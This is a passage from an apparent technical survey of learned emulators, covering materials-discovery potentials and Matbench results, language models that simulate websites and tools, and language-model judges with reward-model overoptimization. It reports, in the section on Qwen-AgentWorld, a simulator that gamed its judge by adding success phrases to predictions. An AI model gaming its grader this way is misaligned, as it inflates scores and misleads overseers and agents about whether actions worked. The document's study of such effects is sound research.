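Chemists raised a similar objection to the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley that mixes, heats and analyses compounds by itself. Berkeley Lab reports that some of GNoME's computations helped to test the A-Lab. Its researchers announced 41 new compounds after 17 days, but chemists had already made some of them (Helix, 2026). In *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, Smit and Garcia (2026) argue that AI needs to be combined with chemical insight to produce real materials, because data are scarce and synthesis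 is difficult.

### The state of the leaderboard

Riebesell and colleagues' benchmark has become the main public comparison of learned potentials. Each model receives a crystal whose atoms have not yet settled and must predict how far above or below the hull the crystal will be once they do. This matches real use, because calculating the settled positions with DFT would require the computation that the emulator is meant to avoid.

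These are some of the results on Matbench Discovery at the end of October 2026. The third column gives the share of a model's "stable" verdicts that DFT confirms. The last column measures errors in predicting how well crystals conduct heat, from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst):

| Model | Date added | Verdicts confirmed | Energy error (meV per atom) | Heat-conduction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3GNet | September 2022 | 44% | 75 | 1.41 |
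| MACE-MP-0 | July 2023 | 58% | 57 | 0.68 |
| NequIP-GNoME | February 2024 | 84% | 35 | – |
| eqV2 M | October 2024 | 92% | 20 | 1.77 |
| eSEN-30M-OAM | March 2025 | 93% | 18 | 0.17 |
| Prophet-OAME-MBD | September 2026 | 93% | 18 | 0.07 |
| DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT | October 2026 | 93% | 17 | 0.08 |

DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT leads with a combined score of 0.913, just ahead of Prophet-OAME-MBD at 0.912. The lead changes often. PET-OAM-XL, from the Swiss university EPFL, took first place early in the year (EPFL, *A New Reference Model for Machine-Learning–Driven Materials Discovery*, 2026) but was eighth by the end of October.

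Predictions of whether a material is stable have barely improved since late 2024, while predictions of heat conduction have improved greatly. A model can do well on the first and poorly on the second. For eqV2 M, 92% of stability predictions were confirmed, but its heat-conduction error is the worst on the list. It predicts forces directly instead of calculating them as the slope of the energy, so its forces and energies may be inconsistent. The other three listed models that predict forces directly also have heat-conduction errors above 1.6.

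The 93% also depends on what share of the candidates are stable. According to Matbench Discovery's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics*, eSEN-30M-OAM classifies 92% of the stable crystals and 1.3% of the unstable ones as stable. If only 1% of candidates were stable, instead of 15%, then at the same rates DFT would confirm just 42% of the model's predictions of stability.

### Accurate forces and unstable simulations

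Letting a crystal's atoms settle takes at most a few hundred steps. Other calculations, such as finding how fast lithium ions move through a battery material, require a molecular dynamics simulation. The potential predicts the forces, and Newton's second law gives the atoms' positions about a femtosecond (a thousandth of a picosecond) later. These two steps then repeat.

*Forces are not Enough* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested learned potentials on small molecules, water, a short peptide and a battery material, in runs of 150,000 to 2.5 million steps. Until then, researchers had mostly judged potentials by their average force error on a test set. In the water simulations, models with lower force errors were not reliably more stable, nor did they reproduce the liquid's structure more accurately. Some simulations became unstable and never recovered, because the atoms drifted into an arrangement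 unlike the training data and the model predicted an enormous force.

An average can easily miss such failures. Suppose a potential predicts an extreme force for one arrangement in 100,000. A test set of 10,000 arrangements, the size Fu and colleagues used for water, would miss the problem about 90% of the time. A simulation of 500,000 steps would run into it more than 99% of the time, if one treats the steps as independent. (Successive steps are in fact very similar, so the real chance would be lower.)

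Fu and colleagues judged the simulations by properties such as the typical distances between atoms and the speed of diffusion. They did not require exact paths, because scientists rarely need them. Climate researchers similarly judge an emulator by its average rainfall.

Researchers now run such tests more routinely. InstaDeep's *Stability testing* runs each potential for 100,000 steps and checks for sudden jumps in temperature and drifting hydrogen atoms. Matbench Discovery's *Molecular Dynamics Metrics* compares 34 models with DFT simulations of 17 materials. CHGNet has the largest errors in forces, in the angles between atoms and in their vibrations. Among better models, force error is less closely related to other errors. HIENet's force error is nearly three times that of TECE-OAM-RRA-1.0, but its predictions of pressure are slightly more accurate. The test is still preliminary, and 17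 materials are too few for a firm ranking.

### Potentials that are too soft

Universal potentials also had an error that almost always went in the same direction. Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024) examined M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0 in *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*. They pictured energy as a landscape with stable arrangements of atoms at the bottom of valleys. The valleys the potentials predicted were too shallow, so the potentials underestimated both the energy of unusual arrangements and the forces pulling atoms back toward stable positions.

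To measure this, they simulated 1,000 compounds at high temperature, plotted each potential's forces against DFT's and fitted a straight line. A slope of 1 means no systematic error. For all three potentials, the slope was below 1 for more than 90% of the compounds. The potentials also mostly underestimated the energies of surfaces and defects, and the energy barriers that magnesium ions cross when they move through a crystal.

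Errors in those barriers matter greatly because the crossing rate falls exponentially with the barrier's height. The best of the three potentials had an average error of 0.30 eV. At room temperature, a barrier 0.30 eV too low makes ions appear to cross about 100,000 times too fast. Because of this over-optimism, someone using such a potential to search for battery materials would mistake poor conductors for excellent ones.

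Deng and colleagues traced the softening to the training data, which came mostly from atoms settling into low-energy arrangements and so contained few examples of higher-energy ones. Because the error was regular, they could remove much of it by fine-tuning on a single extra DFT calculation for the material. This repair needs unusually little computation, but it works only for errors that follow a simple pattern.

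The problem can persist after fine-tuning if the soft potential also generates the training examples. The soft potential will simulate a liquid wrongly and produce the wrong arrangements of atoms. DFT can correct the energies of those arrangements but can't supply the missing ones. *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies this by comparing examples from the original potential with examples from a series of improved versions, each fine-tuned on the data collected so far.

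Newer potentials have largely fixed the softening in one respect, the bias in their predictions of heat conduction. Matbench Discovery's *MLFF Phonon Modeling Metrics* measures this bias across 103 crystals, with 0 meaning that the errors lean neither high nor low. CHGNet scores −1.68, M3GNet −1.29 and MACE-MP-0 −0.28, while three leading models from 2026 are all within 0.01 of zero.

More varied training data explain part of the improvement. Two versions of eSEN-30M use nearly identical networks but different training datasets. The version trained on about 1.6 million atomic arrangements scores −0.11, and the one trained on 113 million scores −0.05. The larger dataset also raised the share of confirmed stability verdicts from 80% to 93%. But heat conduction depends on small vibrations near the bottom of an energy valley, so these results don't show that the newer models get surfaces, defects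 or barriers right.

### Fair comparisons of speed

People use emulators mainly because they are fast, and claims about their speed depend on which method they are compared with. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed learned solvers for the equations of fluid flow. They found that 60 of the 76 articles (79%) that claimed to beat a standard numerical method had used a weak baseline.

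For example, suppose a learned solver takes one second and is accurate to 1%, and a standard solver takes 100 seconds to reach 0.001%. The learned solver is 100 times faster in this comparison, but that advantage would disappear if the standard solver could also reach 1% in one second on a coarser grid.

McGreivy and Hakim also found widespread reporting bias, with negative results less likely to be published. Their count makes published speed-ups in this field poor evidence of how much time a learned solver would save. It doesn't show that 79% of the claims are false, since some of those solvers might also beat a strong baseline.

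Materials potentials are less exposed to this problem. They are all tested on the same public benchmark, and their advantage over DFT is too large for a more efficient DFT program to remove. The benchmark measures how much a model speeds up discovery compared with picking crystals at random. This baseline is stronger than it sounds because the crystals were made by swapping chemically similar elements, so 15% of them were already stable.

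### A cheap filter and a more trusted check

GNoME and the benchmark both use the emulator to filter candidates and DFT to decide which are stable. In the example with 1,000 candidates, the emulator passed 31. Running DFT on those 31 would identify the 8 stable ones with about 3% of the computation needed to run it on every candidate. The 23 false positives would waste some computer time, but DFT would remove them, so the final list would be as sound as DFT however often the emulator is wrong.

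The emulator's false rejections do more lasting harm, because researchers never run DFT on the two stable candidates it rejected. With a looser cutoff that passed everything the emulator placed less than 20 meV above the hull, nearly all 10 stable candidates would get through, but researchers would have to check about 167 candidates with DFT instead of 31. They can choose the cutoff according to how many DFT calculations they can run.

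An emulator would need to be much more accurate to serve as the final check than to suggest candidates for DFT to check. Riebesell and colleagues mention a catalyst project in which the learned models were not accurate enough to replace DFT but still made the search much faster, with DFT confirming their picks.

The same reasoning applies when DFT is the filter and experiment is the more trusted check. A list that has passed only DFT has been selected for DFT's errors, such as the ordered arrangement of terbium and samarium. Laboratories can test only a small part of it. At the A-Lab's reported pace of 41 compounds in 17 days, making all 381,000 of GNoME's stable crystals would take more than 400 years.

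## Language models that simulate websites, tools and text worlds

Materials researchers can run DFT as often as their computers allow, but an AI agent that works on websites has fewer chances to practise. Although every website runs on a program that people wrote, outsiders can't copy or reset that program, and the agent may not be able to undo mistakes such as placing a wrong order or deleting an account. One alternative is to have a language model predict how the website would respond.

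The language model reads a description of the current state and an action, then writes a description of the next state. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a text world model. The next state can be a web page, a tool's reply or a room in a text game. If the agent types a command that lists the files in a folder, the model writes the list that a real terminal would show. Some models write the whole next state, while others write only what changed. Writing only the changes suits web pages, because a click usually alters a few items on a long page.

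Language models have been trained on many web pages, so they can often predict what a button does on a site that nobody has modelled. They also let an agent practise where real trials can't be run, such as on a company's private system. But like the video models, they usually keep no separate record of the state, so they must infer from the preceding text what a file edited forty commands ago now contains.

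### GPT-4 as a game engine

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, were the first to measure directly how accurate such predictions are. They recorded 76,369 state transitions from 31 small text games about science and everyday life. Each state was a structured list of every object and its properties. For 2,954 of the transitions, they gave GPT-4 the true state, an action and usually the game's rules, and asked for the next state.

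They also separated an action's direct effect from what the environment then does by itself. When a player turns on a tap, the direct effect is that the tap is on, and the environment's response is that the cup below it fills. The table gives GPT-4's best accuracy across the different versions of the test:

| Prediction | When something changed | When nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the action | 77.1% | 90.2% |
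| Response of the environment | 49.7% | 93.8% |
| Both together | 59.9% | 73.9% |

GPT-4 handled simple on-or-off properties well. Most errors involved properties that require arithmetic, such as the temperature of heated water, or common sense, such as the aperture of a camera. It sometimes gave a wrong new value and sometimes left the old one in place. It missed more of the environment's responses when it also had to predict the direct effects of the action. Such omissions are dangerous when a simulator is used to check a plan, because a plan that leaves the tap running looks fine if the simulated sink never overflows.

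In these games, GPT-4 was better at judging the player's progress than at predicting the next state. Given the correct next state and a set of rules, it judged progress correctly in up to 92% of cases.

Four of the researchers tried the task on five games where GPT-4 did especially badly. They averaged 80%, compared with 49% for GPT-4. The comparison favours the humans, because the researchers picked transitions so that GPT-4 would be wrong on about half of them. The result still shows that the task is feasible for people who know the games.

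### From one step to fifty

This test covered only single steps. In a rollout of n steps that are each correct with probability p, the chance that all of them are correct is p^n if errors are independent. Wang and colleagues calculated that GPT-4's 59.9% leaves less than a 1% chance after ten steps. Higher accuracies give these results:

| Accuracy per step | All of 10 steps correct | All of 50 steps correct |
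|---|---|---|
| 59.9% | 0.6% | about 1 in 130 billion |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

A 50-step rollout that is free of errors nine times out of ten would need an accuracy of about 99.8% per step.

In practice, errors are not independent, partly because some situations are much harder to predict than others. Suppose a model is always right in nine games out of ten and always wrong in the tenth. Its accuracy is 90% per step, and 90% of its 50-step rollouts are entirely correct. If its errors were independent, only 0.5% would be. *SynthTools* (2025) found this kind of clustering in a language model that simulates software tools. A language-model judge rated 86% of the simulated replies correct. With independent errors, 58% to 69% of the tools would have made at most one error in eight to ten calls. The actual share was over 89%, so a few tools accounted for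 most of the errors.

Long rollouts are still worse because errors compound. The formula also counts errors that don't affect the plan. But *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) warns that an agent may decide differently in the predicted state even when its text closely matches the real one. For example, a predicted shop page could match the real one except for the words "sold out".

### Newer models and small specialists

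In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on different environments, so their results can't be compared directly with GPT-4's. ALFWorld is a set of household tasks, SciWorld covers school science, TextWorld is a text adventure and WebShop is a simulated online shop. The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 40,000 to 70,000 recorded attempts in each environment. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real text exactly:

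| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown three examples | Trained small model | Success of replayed plans, relative to direct play |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77% | 99.9% | 96% |
| SciWorld | 73% | 98.6% | 91% |
| TextWorld | 49% | 70.6% | 92% |
| WebShop | 57% | 79.1% | 67% |

The last column covers whole rollouts. Seven agents attempted tasks inside the trained model, and the researchers replayed their actions in the real environment. The column shows the success rate of these replays divided by the agents' success rate when working directly in the real environment.

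The small specialist beat a much larger general model in every environment, though part of its advantage may come from learning each environment's exact wording. Exact matching can be misleading. In TextWorld, an accuracy of 70.6% per step would make only 3% of ten-step rollouts entirely correct, yet the replayed plans succeeded nearly as often as direct play. Many of the mismatches were probably different descriptions of the same state.

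The model is clearly over-optimistic about some agents, which is not visible in averages across agents. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest agent, completed every TextWorld task inside the model, but only 69% of those attempts worked when replayed in the real environment. Li and colleagues attribute this to weak agents taking actions unlike those in the training recordings, which all came from the stronger GPT-4o. In a smaller experiment on SciWorld, training on recordings from several agents raised the ratio of GPT-4o-mini's replayed success rate to its direct success rate from 49% to 81%. An agent that is still learning poses the same problem because its behaviour keeps changing.

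The trained model did worst in WebShop because it could not predict the varied search results. Starting GPT-4o's rollouts from real search results raised its ratio from 56% to nearly 100%. A few real observations can therefore remove much of the drift, as with robot rollouts that start from real recordings.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) tests 2026 models on more realistic software. Its 2,170 test cases come from real terminals, code repositories, web searches, websites, phones, desktop computers and software tools. A judge compares each predicted response with the real one and scores it for format, facts, consistency, realism and completeness.

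The Qwen Team's model, trained on records of more than 10 million interactions, came first with 58.7 out of 100. GPT-5.4 scored 58.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56.6. These scores measure quality, so they are not comparable with GPT-4's 59.9% accuracy. The team also built the test, and its model's lead is small, so the ranking is less informative than the differences between domains. The best score was about 70 for tools and 68 for code repositories but only 38 for web search, where a good prediction requires knowing what is on the web today.

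During training, the Qwen Team's simulator also learned to hack its judge by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions. These phrases raised its score without making the predictions more accurate. An agent would take such a reply as evidence that its action had worked, so the hacking biased the simulator towards reporting success. The team reduced the problem by basing a tenth of the reward on fixed programmatic checks and requiring exact matches wherever the true output was predictable.

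### Imagining a click before making it

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces WebDreamer, which uses a language model to plan actions on websites. At each step, GPT-4o proposes several actions and discards the irrelevant ones. For each remaining action, it writes a short description of how the page would change, then scores the predicted result as complete, on track or incorrect. The agent carries out the action with the best average score and repeats the process from the real page that results.

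The researchers compared it with an agent that simply picks the next action, and with tree search, which tries actions for real and backtracks when they fail:

| Test | No simulation | WebDreamer | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 233 tasks on three copied websites | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| 100 tasks on live websites (Online-Mind2Web) | 26.0% | 37.0% | – |
| 104 tasks on live websites (Mind2Web-Live) | 20.2% | 25.0% | – |

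The gains on live websites confirm that the imagined outcomes are useful outside a sandbox, although the last row represents only five extra tasks. Tree search has no scores on live websites because it has to reset the site whenever it backtracks. On the copied websites, it did slightly better than WebDreamer but took about four times as long.

Most of the improvement disappeared when Gu and colleagues removed the simulation and scored the proposed actions directly. WebDreamer worked best when it simulated a single step, and its advantage shrank at two and three steps. In longer rollouts, the model tended to propose clicking a helpful button even when the simulated page didn't have one. Every path then seemed to lead towards the goal, so the scores could no longer separate good first actions from bad ones.

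Li and colleagues used their trained model more directly as a verifier. Buying a product in WebShop ends the task and can't be undone, so their agents simulated each purchase first and went ahead only if the model predicted success. With up to four checks, GPT-4o's success rate in the actual WebShop environment rose from 29% to 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 61% to 65%. With up to 50 checks, GPT-4o reached 37% but Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to 62%. The researchers suggest that repeated checking changes how an agent behaves and leads it into situations their model predicts less well. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they give no sign that consulting a learned check more often makes it reliable.

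### Practice on synthetic experience

Training an agent demands more of a simulator than choosing between a few clicks does. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DreamGym, which trains web and household agents entirely on text that a language model generates. The simulator is an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on recorded attempts. Before each prediction, it retrieves similar past experiences and writes out its reasoning. It also judges whether the agent has completed the task, and generates variations of tasks that the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails.

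The researchers trained three small language models with two standard algorithms, then tested every agent in the original environment. These are average success rates over the six combinations:

| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 real steps | 64.2% | 69.5% | 6.4% |
| Synthetic experience only | 62.5% | 63.9% | 11.8% |
| Synthetic experience, then 5,000 real steps | 70.2% | 70.9% | 12.2% |

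Synthetic practice nearly matched real practice in WebShop and fell somewhat short in ALFWorld. It did better than real practice on WebArena, a set of realistic websites that are slow to run and hard to reset. But success rates there were still low, at 9.1% to 14.5%, which is inconsistent with Chen and colleagues' own claim that agents exceeded 30%. The label "synthetic only" is also incomplete, because the simulator learned from real recordings.

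DreamGym gives its simulator the agent's task. Dreamer 4 withheld the task from its model so that the model would not generate whatever the agent was looking for. Tests in the original environments show that giving DreamGym's simulator the task did not ruin the training, but not how much better an agent might have done if the simulator had run without the task.

The Qwen Team's results suggest that training an agent in simulation requires a good simulator and detailed instructions. The team generated 4,000 practice environments for an agent that handles everyday office tasks such as sorting email. Practice in a simulator the team had trained raised the agent's score on one outside test from 47.9 to 55.0. When a general-purpose Qwen model was the simulator, the score after practice was 47.8.

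Even the trained simulator was not enough for agents that use software tools. Simulated practice without extra information changed the success rate on one benchmark from 32.4% to 31.5%. The rate rose to 36.1% when the team gave the simulator the contents of the hidden databases, the errors to introduce and the final state that counted as success. The team took this information from successful attempts in real environments, so the simulator did not have to guess it.

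The team avoided the problem of unknown facts differently when it trained search agents. It built 1,000 fictional worlds, each with a database of 300 to 500 rows, and had the simulator write search results to match. A database query supplied the correct answers. Because the facts are invented, the simulator can't be wrong about the real world, though it can still contradict the database. On a test with real web searches, the agent's score rose from 34 to 50, compared with 46 for an agent that had practised on a live search engine for the same number of training steps. Search skills carry over from invented facts to real ones, but knowing whether a particular plan will work depends on the real facts.

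### Emulated tools in safety tests

Testing an agent on a real bank account or a hospital's real records would be reckless. ToolEmu, introduced in 2023, has GPT-4 write the tools' replies instead. The instructions it gives the agent are harmless but leave out something important. One version of the emulator also sets up situations designed to provoke mistakes, according to *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), which uses ToolEmu to test whether agents are safer if they can quit a task.

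*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that ToolEmu covers 311 tools and 144 test cases. Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures it found to be real risks. This figure reflects their opinion of what could happen, not the number of failures reproduced with real tools. A test took about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours in a real sandbox.

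As with driving simulators, missed failures matter more than false alarms, and the figure doesn't measure how many failures ToolEmu misses. If an emulated bank requires confirmation before a large transfer and the real bank doesn't, a careless agent will look safe. The tests are also designed to provoke accidents, so their results can't be used to estimate how often accidents happen in ordinary use.

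*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) also simulates every tool in its safety tests, but keeps a record of the environment's state in the computer's memory. The tools update this record and base their replies on it. An emulated account's balance can then stay consistent from one call to the next, which a language model working only from the conversation can't guarantee.

### Simulators written as code

A language model can also write the simulator as a program. In WorldCoder, which Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis introduced in 2024, the model writes Python functions that compute the next state and the reward. The agent plans with the program, acts in the real environment and records what happens. If the program mispredicts a recorded transition, the language model revises it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that running the finished program requires no language model.

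A related method, GIF-MCTS, uses previously recorded transitions as unit tests. It searches through many versions of the program. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), each step adds new code, improves code that fails some tests, or fixes code that crashes. *Agentic World Modeling* reports that GIF-MCTS has been applied to 18 environments, and that WorldCoder can move to a new environment by editing its existing program.

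When several programs are possible, WorldCoder deliberately selects one in which a planner can reach a reward. This optimism leads the agent to explore. If the agent finds no reward, the recording of its attempt shows that the program is wrong. This works when the agent can replay the game, but it would be a bad way to choose a simulator for a plan that the agent can try only once.

A simulator written as code avoids several weaknesses of direct simulation. It keeps a lasting record of the state and does arithmetic correctly. It also produces the same result given the same input and random seed, so programmers can trace an error to a particular line. Correcting that line fixes the rule wherever it applies, whereas further training of a neural network can make it worse at things it previously got right.

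But a program can match every recording and still be wrong. Suppose a language model writes a simulator of an online shop from recordings in which no customer entered the same discount code twice. The program might subtract the discount each time the code is entered, and a planner would soon learn to exploit this by re-entering the code until a laptop was free.

Testing on fresh recordings gives a partial guarantee. If a program correctly predicts 3,000 randomly chosen transitions that were not used to write it, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on similar transitions is below 0.1%. The chance of an error in a 50-step plan is then below about 5%, provided that the plan resembles the recorded behaviour. A planner that searches for loopholes produces plans that don't. Unlike a neural network, however, the program can be read by a programmer, who may notice the missing discount rule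 before a planner exploits it.

Much like a simulator that a person wrote in a hurry, one written by a language model consists of explicit rules and is only as trustworthy as its testing and review. Its main advantage is that it takes far less work to write. Verifiers could therefore cover many games, tools and business systems whose rules are simple enough to program but which nobody has had time to model.

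Recent projects often use such code in a limited role. *Code World Model* (2026) has a coding agent maintain a world's rules and state as a program, while a video model draws the scene. *ProDVI* (2026) generates practice data from programs that aren't expected to be faithful. It uses the data to prepare part of an agent before real training begins, then discards the programs, so their mistakes can't mislead a planner.

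People's behaviour is much harder to write down as rules. The survey of text world models by Li and colleagues lists executable programs for physical, digital and abstract worlds, but none for social ones. Simulations of people rely on language models instead. A remark can have many plausible replies, and the model in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reasons about several that a user might give before it predicts one. A recorded conversation contains only the reply the user gave, so it can't show whether the model assigned the right probabilities to the other possible replies.

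## Language models as judges

A language model that simulates a conversation can predict the other person's reply, but a judge still has to decide whether the conversation achieved its purpose. Developers now use language models as judges to test and train AI systems.

### Three forms of judging

In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers can turn many such choices into scores by training a reward model, a network that gives each answer y a number r(y). The usual assumption is that answer a beats answer b with probability

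P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

An answer that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of being chosen over it, and a 2-point lead raises that to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The scores show which answer is better, but not whether either is good enough.

Another form is the rubric, a written list of criteria with points attached. For a question about a baby with a fever, a rubric might award points for asking the baby's age and for saying when to see a doctor at once, and deduct points for suggesting a dangerous dose. The judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and the score is the share of available points the answer earns.

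A judge can also check a solution step by step, listing the errors it finds before giving a verdict. This takes more computation, but it can catch a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning.

### Accuracy on hard comparisons

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and Montgomery, 2024) tested judges on 350 pairs of answers in which one is objectively correct. The pairs cover general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. At the time, GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing.

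Judges have improved a great deal since. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 language models on JudgeBench and two other benchmarks in March and April 2026. One of these, MT-Bench, compares a judge's choices between chatbot replies with those of human experts. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Released | JudgeBench, share correct | JudgeBench, κ | MT-Bench, κ |
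|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 67% | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 75% | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 83% | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 96% | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 96% | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 81% | 0.61 | 0.46 |

The statistic κ (kappa) corrects for chance. If p_o is the share of verdicts that match and p_e is the share that would match by chance, then

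κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Norman and colleagues switched off extended reasoning in several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so those judges might do better in normal use. But the JudgeBench pairs have been public since 2024, and newer models may have seen some of them in training. A judge that can solve a problem can also pick the answer that matches its own, so high accuracy on JudgeBench is weaker evidence of how well it judges problems it can't solve.

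A model's rank on one benchmark is a poor guide to its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but second to last on JudgeBench.

### Agreement with people

On MT-Bench, the judges matched the experts' choices 79% to 85% of the time, but κ was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about a third. At that rate, however, 85% agreement would give a κ of 0.78 by their formula. Much of the gap probably arises because the agreement figure leaves out comparisons that the experts called a tie.

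Raw agreement can be misleading when nearly all the answers deserve the same verdict. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge assessed whether 105 responses described something faithfully. It called every one faithful, which matched the researchers' verdicts on 102 responses but missed all three inaccurate ones. As a verifier it was complete but not at all sound, and its κ was 0.

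People also disagree with each other, so a judge's agreement with them should be compared with their agreement among themselves. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which looks for undesirable behaviour in AI responses, a judge agreed with human raters 86.7% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared a judge with five experts on whether a proposed law was valid. The judge's κ was 0.82, while κ between pairs of experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.91.

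Language-model judges do worse where the standard is more subjective. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) had five judges and three people rate the same answers to questions about culture. When they rated how well each answer did its task, the correlation between judges and people was 88% as high as the correlation among the people. On two more subjective rubrics, it was 58% and 66% as high. The study also found that judges can agree with each other without agreeing with people, so a unanimous panel of judges is weaker evidence than it seems.

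### Position, length and the judge's own answers

Many judges favour an answer because of its position. Norman and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the first position's win rate was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19 points for Qwen 3 8B, a small model, so with Qwen one position won 69% of the time.

Asking a judge the same question again doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B was among the most consistent judges in the study, with a test–retest reliability of 0.99, partly because it kept favouring the same position.

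The direction of the bias can also change between tasks. GPT-4o-mini mostly favoured the first answer in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small study of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, the model favoured the second answer in 83% of the cases where order affected its verdict. Developers therefore can't correct for position with a fixed adjustment. They can show each pair in both orders and discard the verdicts that change.

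The effect of length is harder to assess because longer answers are sometimes better. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict, below 0.011 for every judge, though they warn that they used only one set of instructions. Other studies compare judges with people and find a larger effect. In spoken dialogues, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) measured a preference for longer answers of 17.3% among judges and 12.9% among people. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that judges, on average, favoured longer answers by 4.7 points more than people did. The difference was 11.3 points for GPT-4o-mini, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured longer answers slightly less than people did.

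Some judges also overrate their own answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) compared judges' scores with human scores and found this bias in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the opposite in Llama 3 8B. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. Using a judge from another company may not remove the bias, since later work cited by *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) links it to how familiar the text is to the judge.

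### How the true score rises and then falls

Small biases matter more once a policy trains against the judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect. Having people score every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained to reproduce its choices. The researchers then optimised a language model against one of the small reward models and used the large one to track the "true" score.

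They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that it writes answers with higher scores. With both methods, the true score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Two formulas fit the true score well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

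reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the average true score, in standard deviations above the original policy's average. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimised policy's answers have moved from the original policy's. A larger α means faster gains at first, and a larger β means the reward model's errors cancel the gains sooner. α and β both depend on the reward model and the method.

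For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. The true score peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5:

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

In this example, ten answers are enough for almost three-quarters of the possible gain, and even 60,000 do little harm.

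For reinforcement learning, the true score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, also invented, the true score peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7 and falls back to zero at d = 7.4. Reducing β to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to d = 4.5, so a slightly more robust judge can support much more training. d grows at different rates under the two methods, so it can't be used to compare them. The reinforcement-learning formula also probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

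Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

Random errors alone would not explain the fall. If a judge's score were the true score plus normally distributed noise, choosing answers with higher scores would raise the true score less than expected, but would never lower it. Gao and colleagues think the true score falls mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, a judge may have learned that longer answers are better, which stops being true once the answers are very long.

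The experiment uses another reward model as the ground truth, so the curves don't show that model's errors. If people had scored the answers, the decline might have started earlier.

### What later work changes

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

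Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the amount of training data. In their idealised model, the true scores of possible answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A judge has learned from M comparisons, a fraction p of all possible answers suits any given question, and the policy's KL divergence can be at most K. The gain in true score is then no more than

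σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original policy can't raise this limit. More data raises it slowly. In the most favourable case, p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises it from about 4.2σ to 5.2σ.

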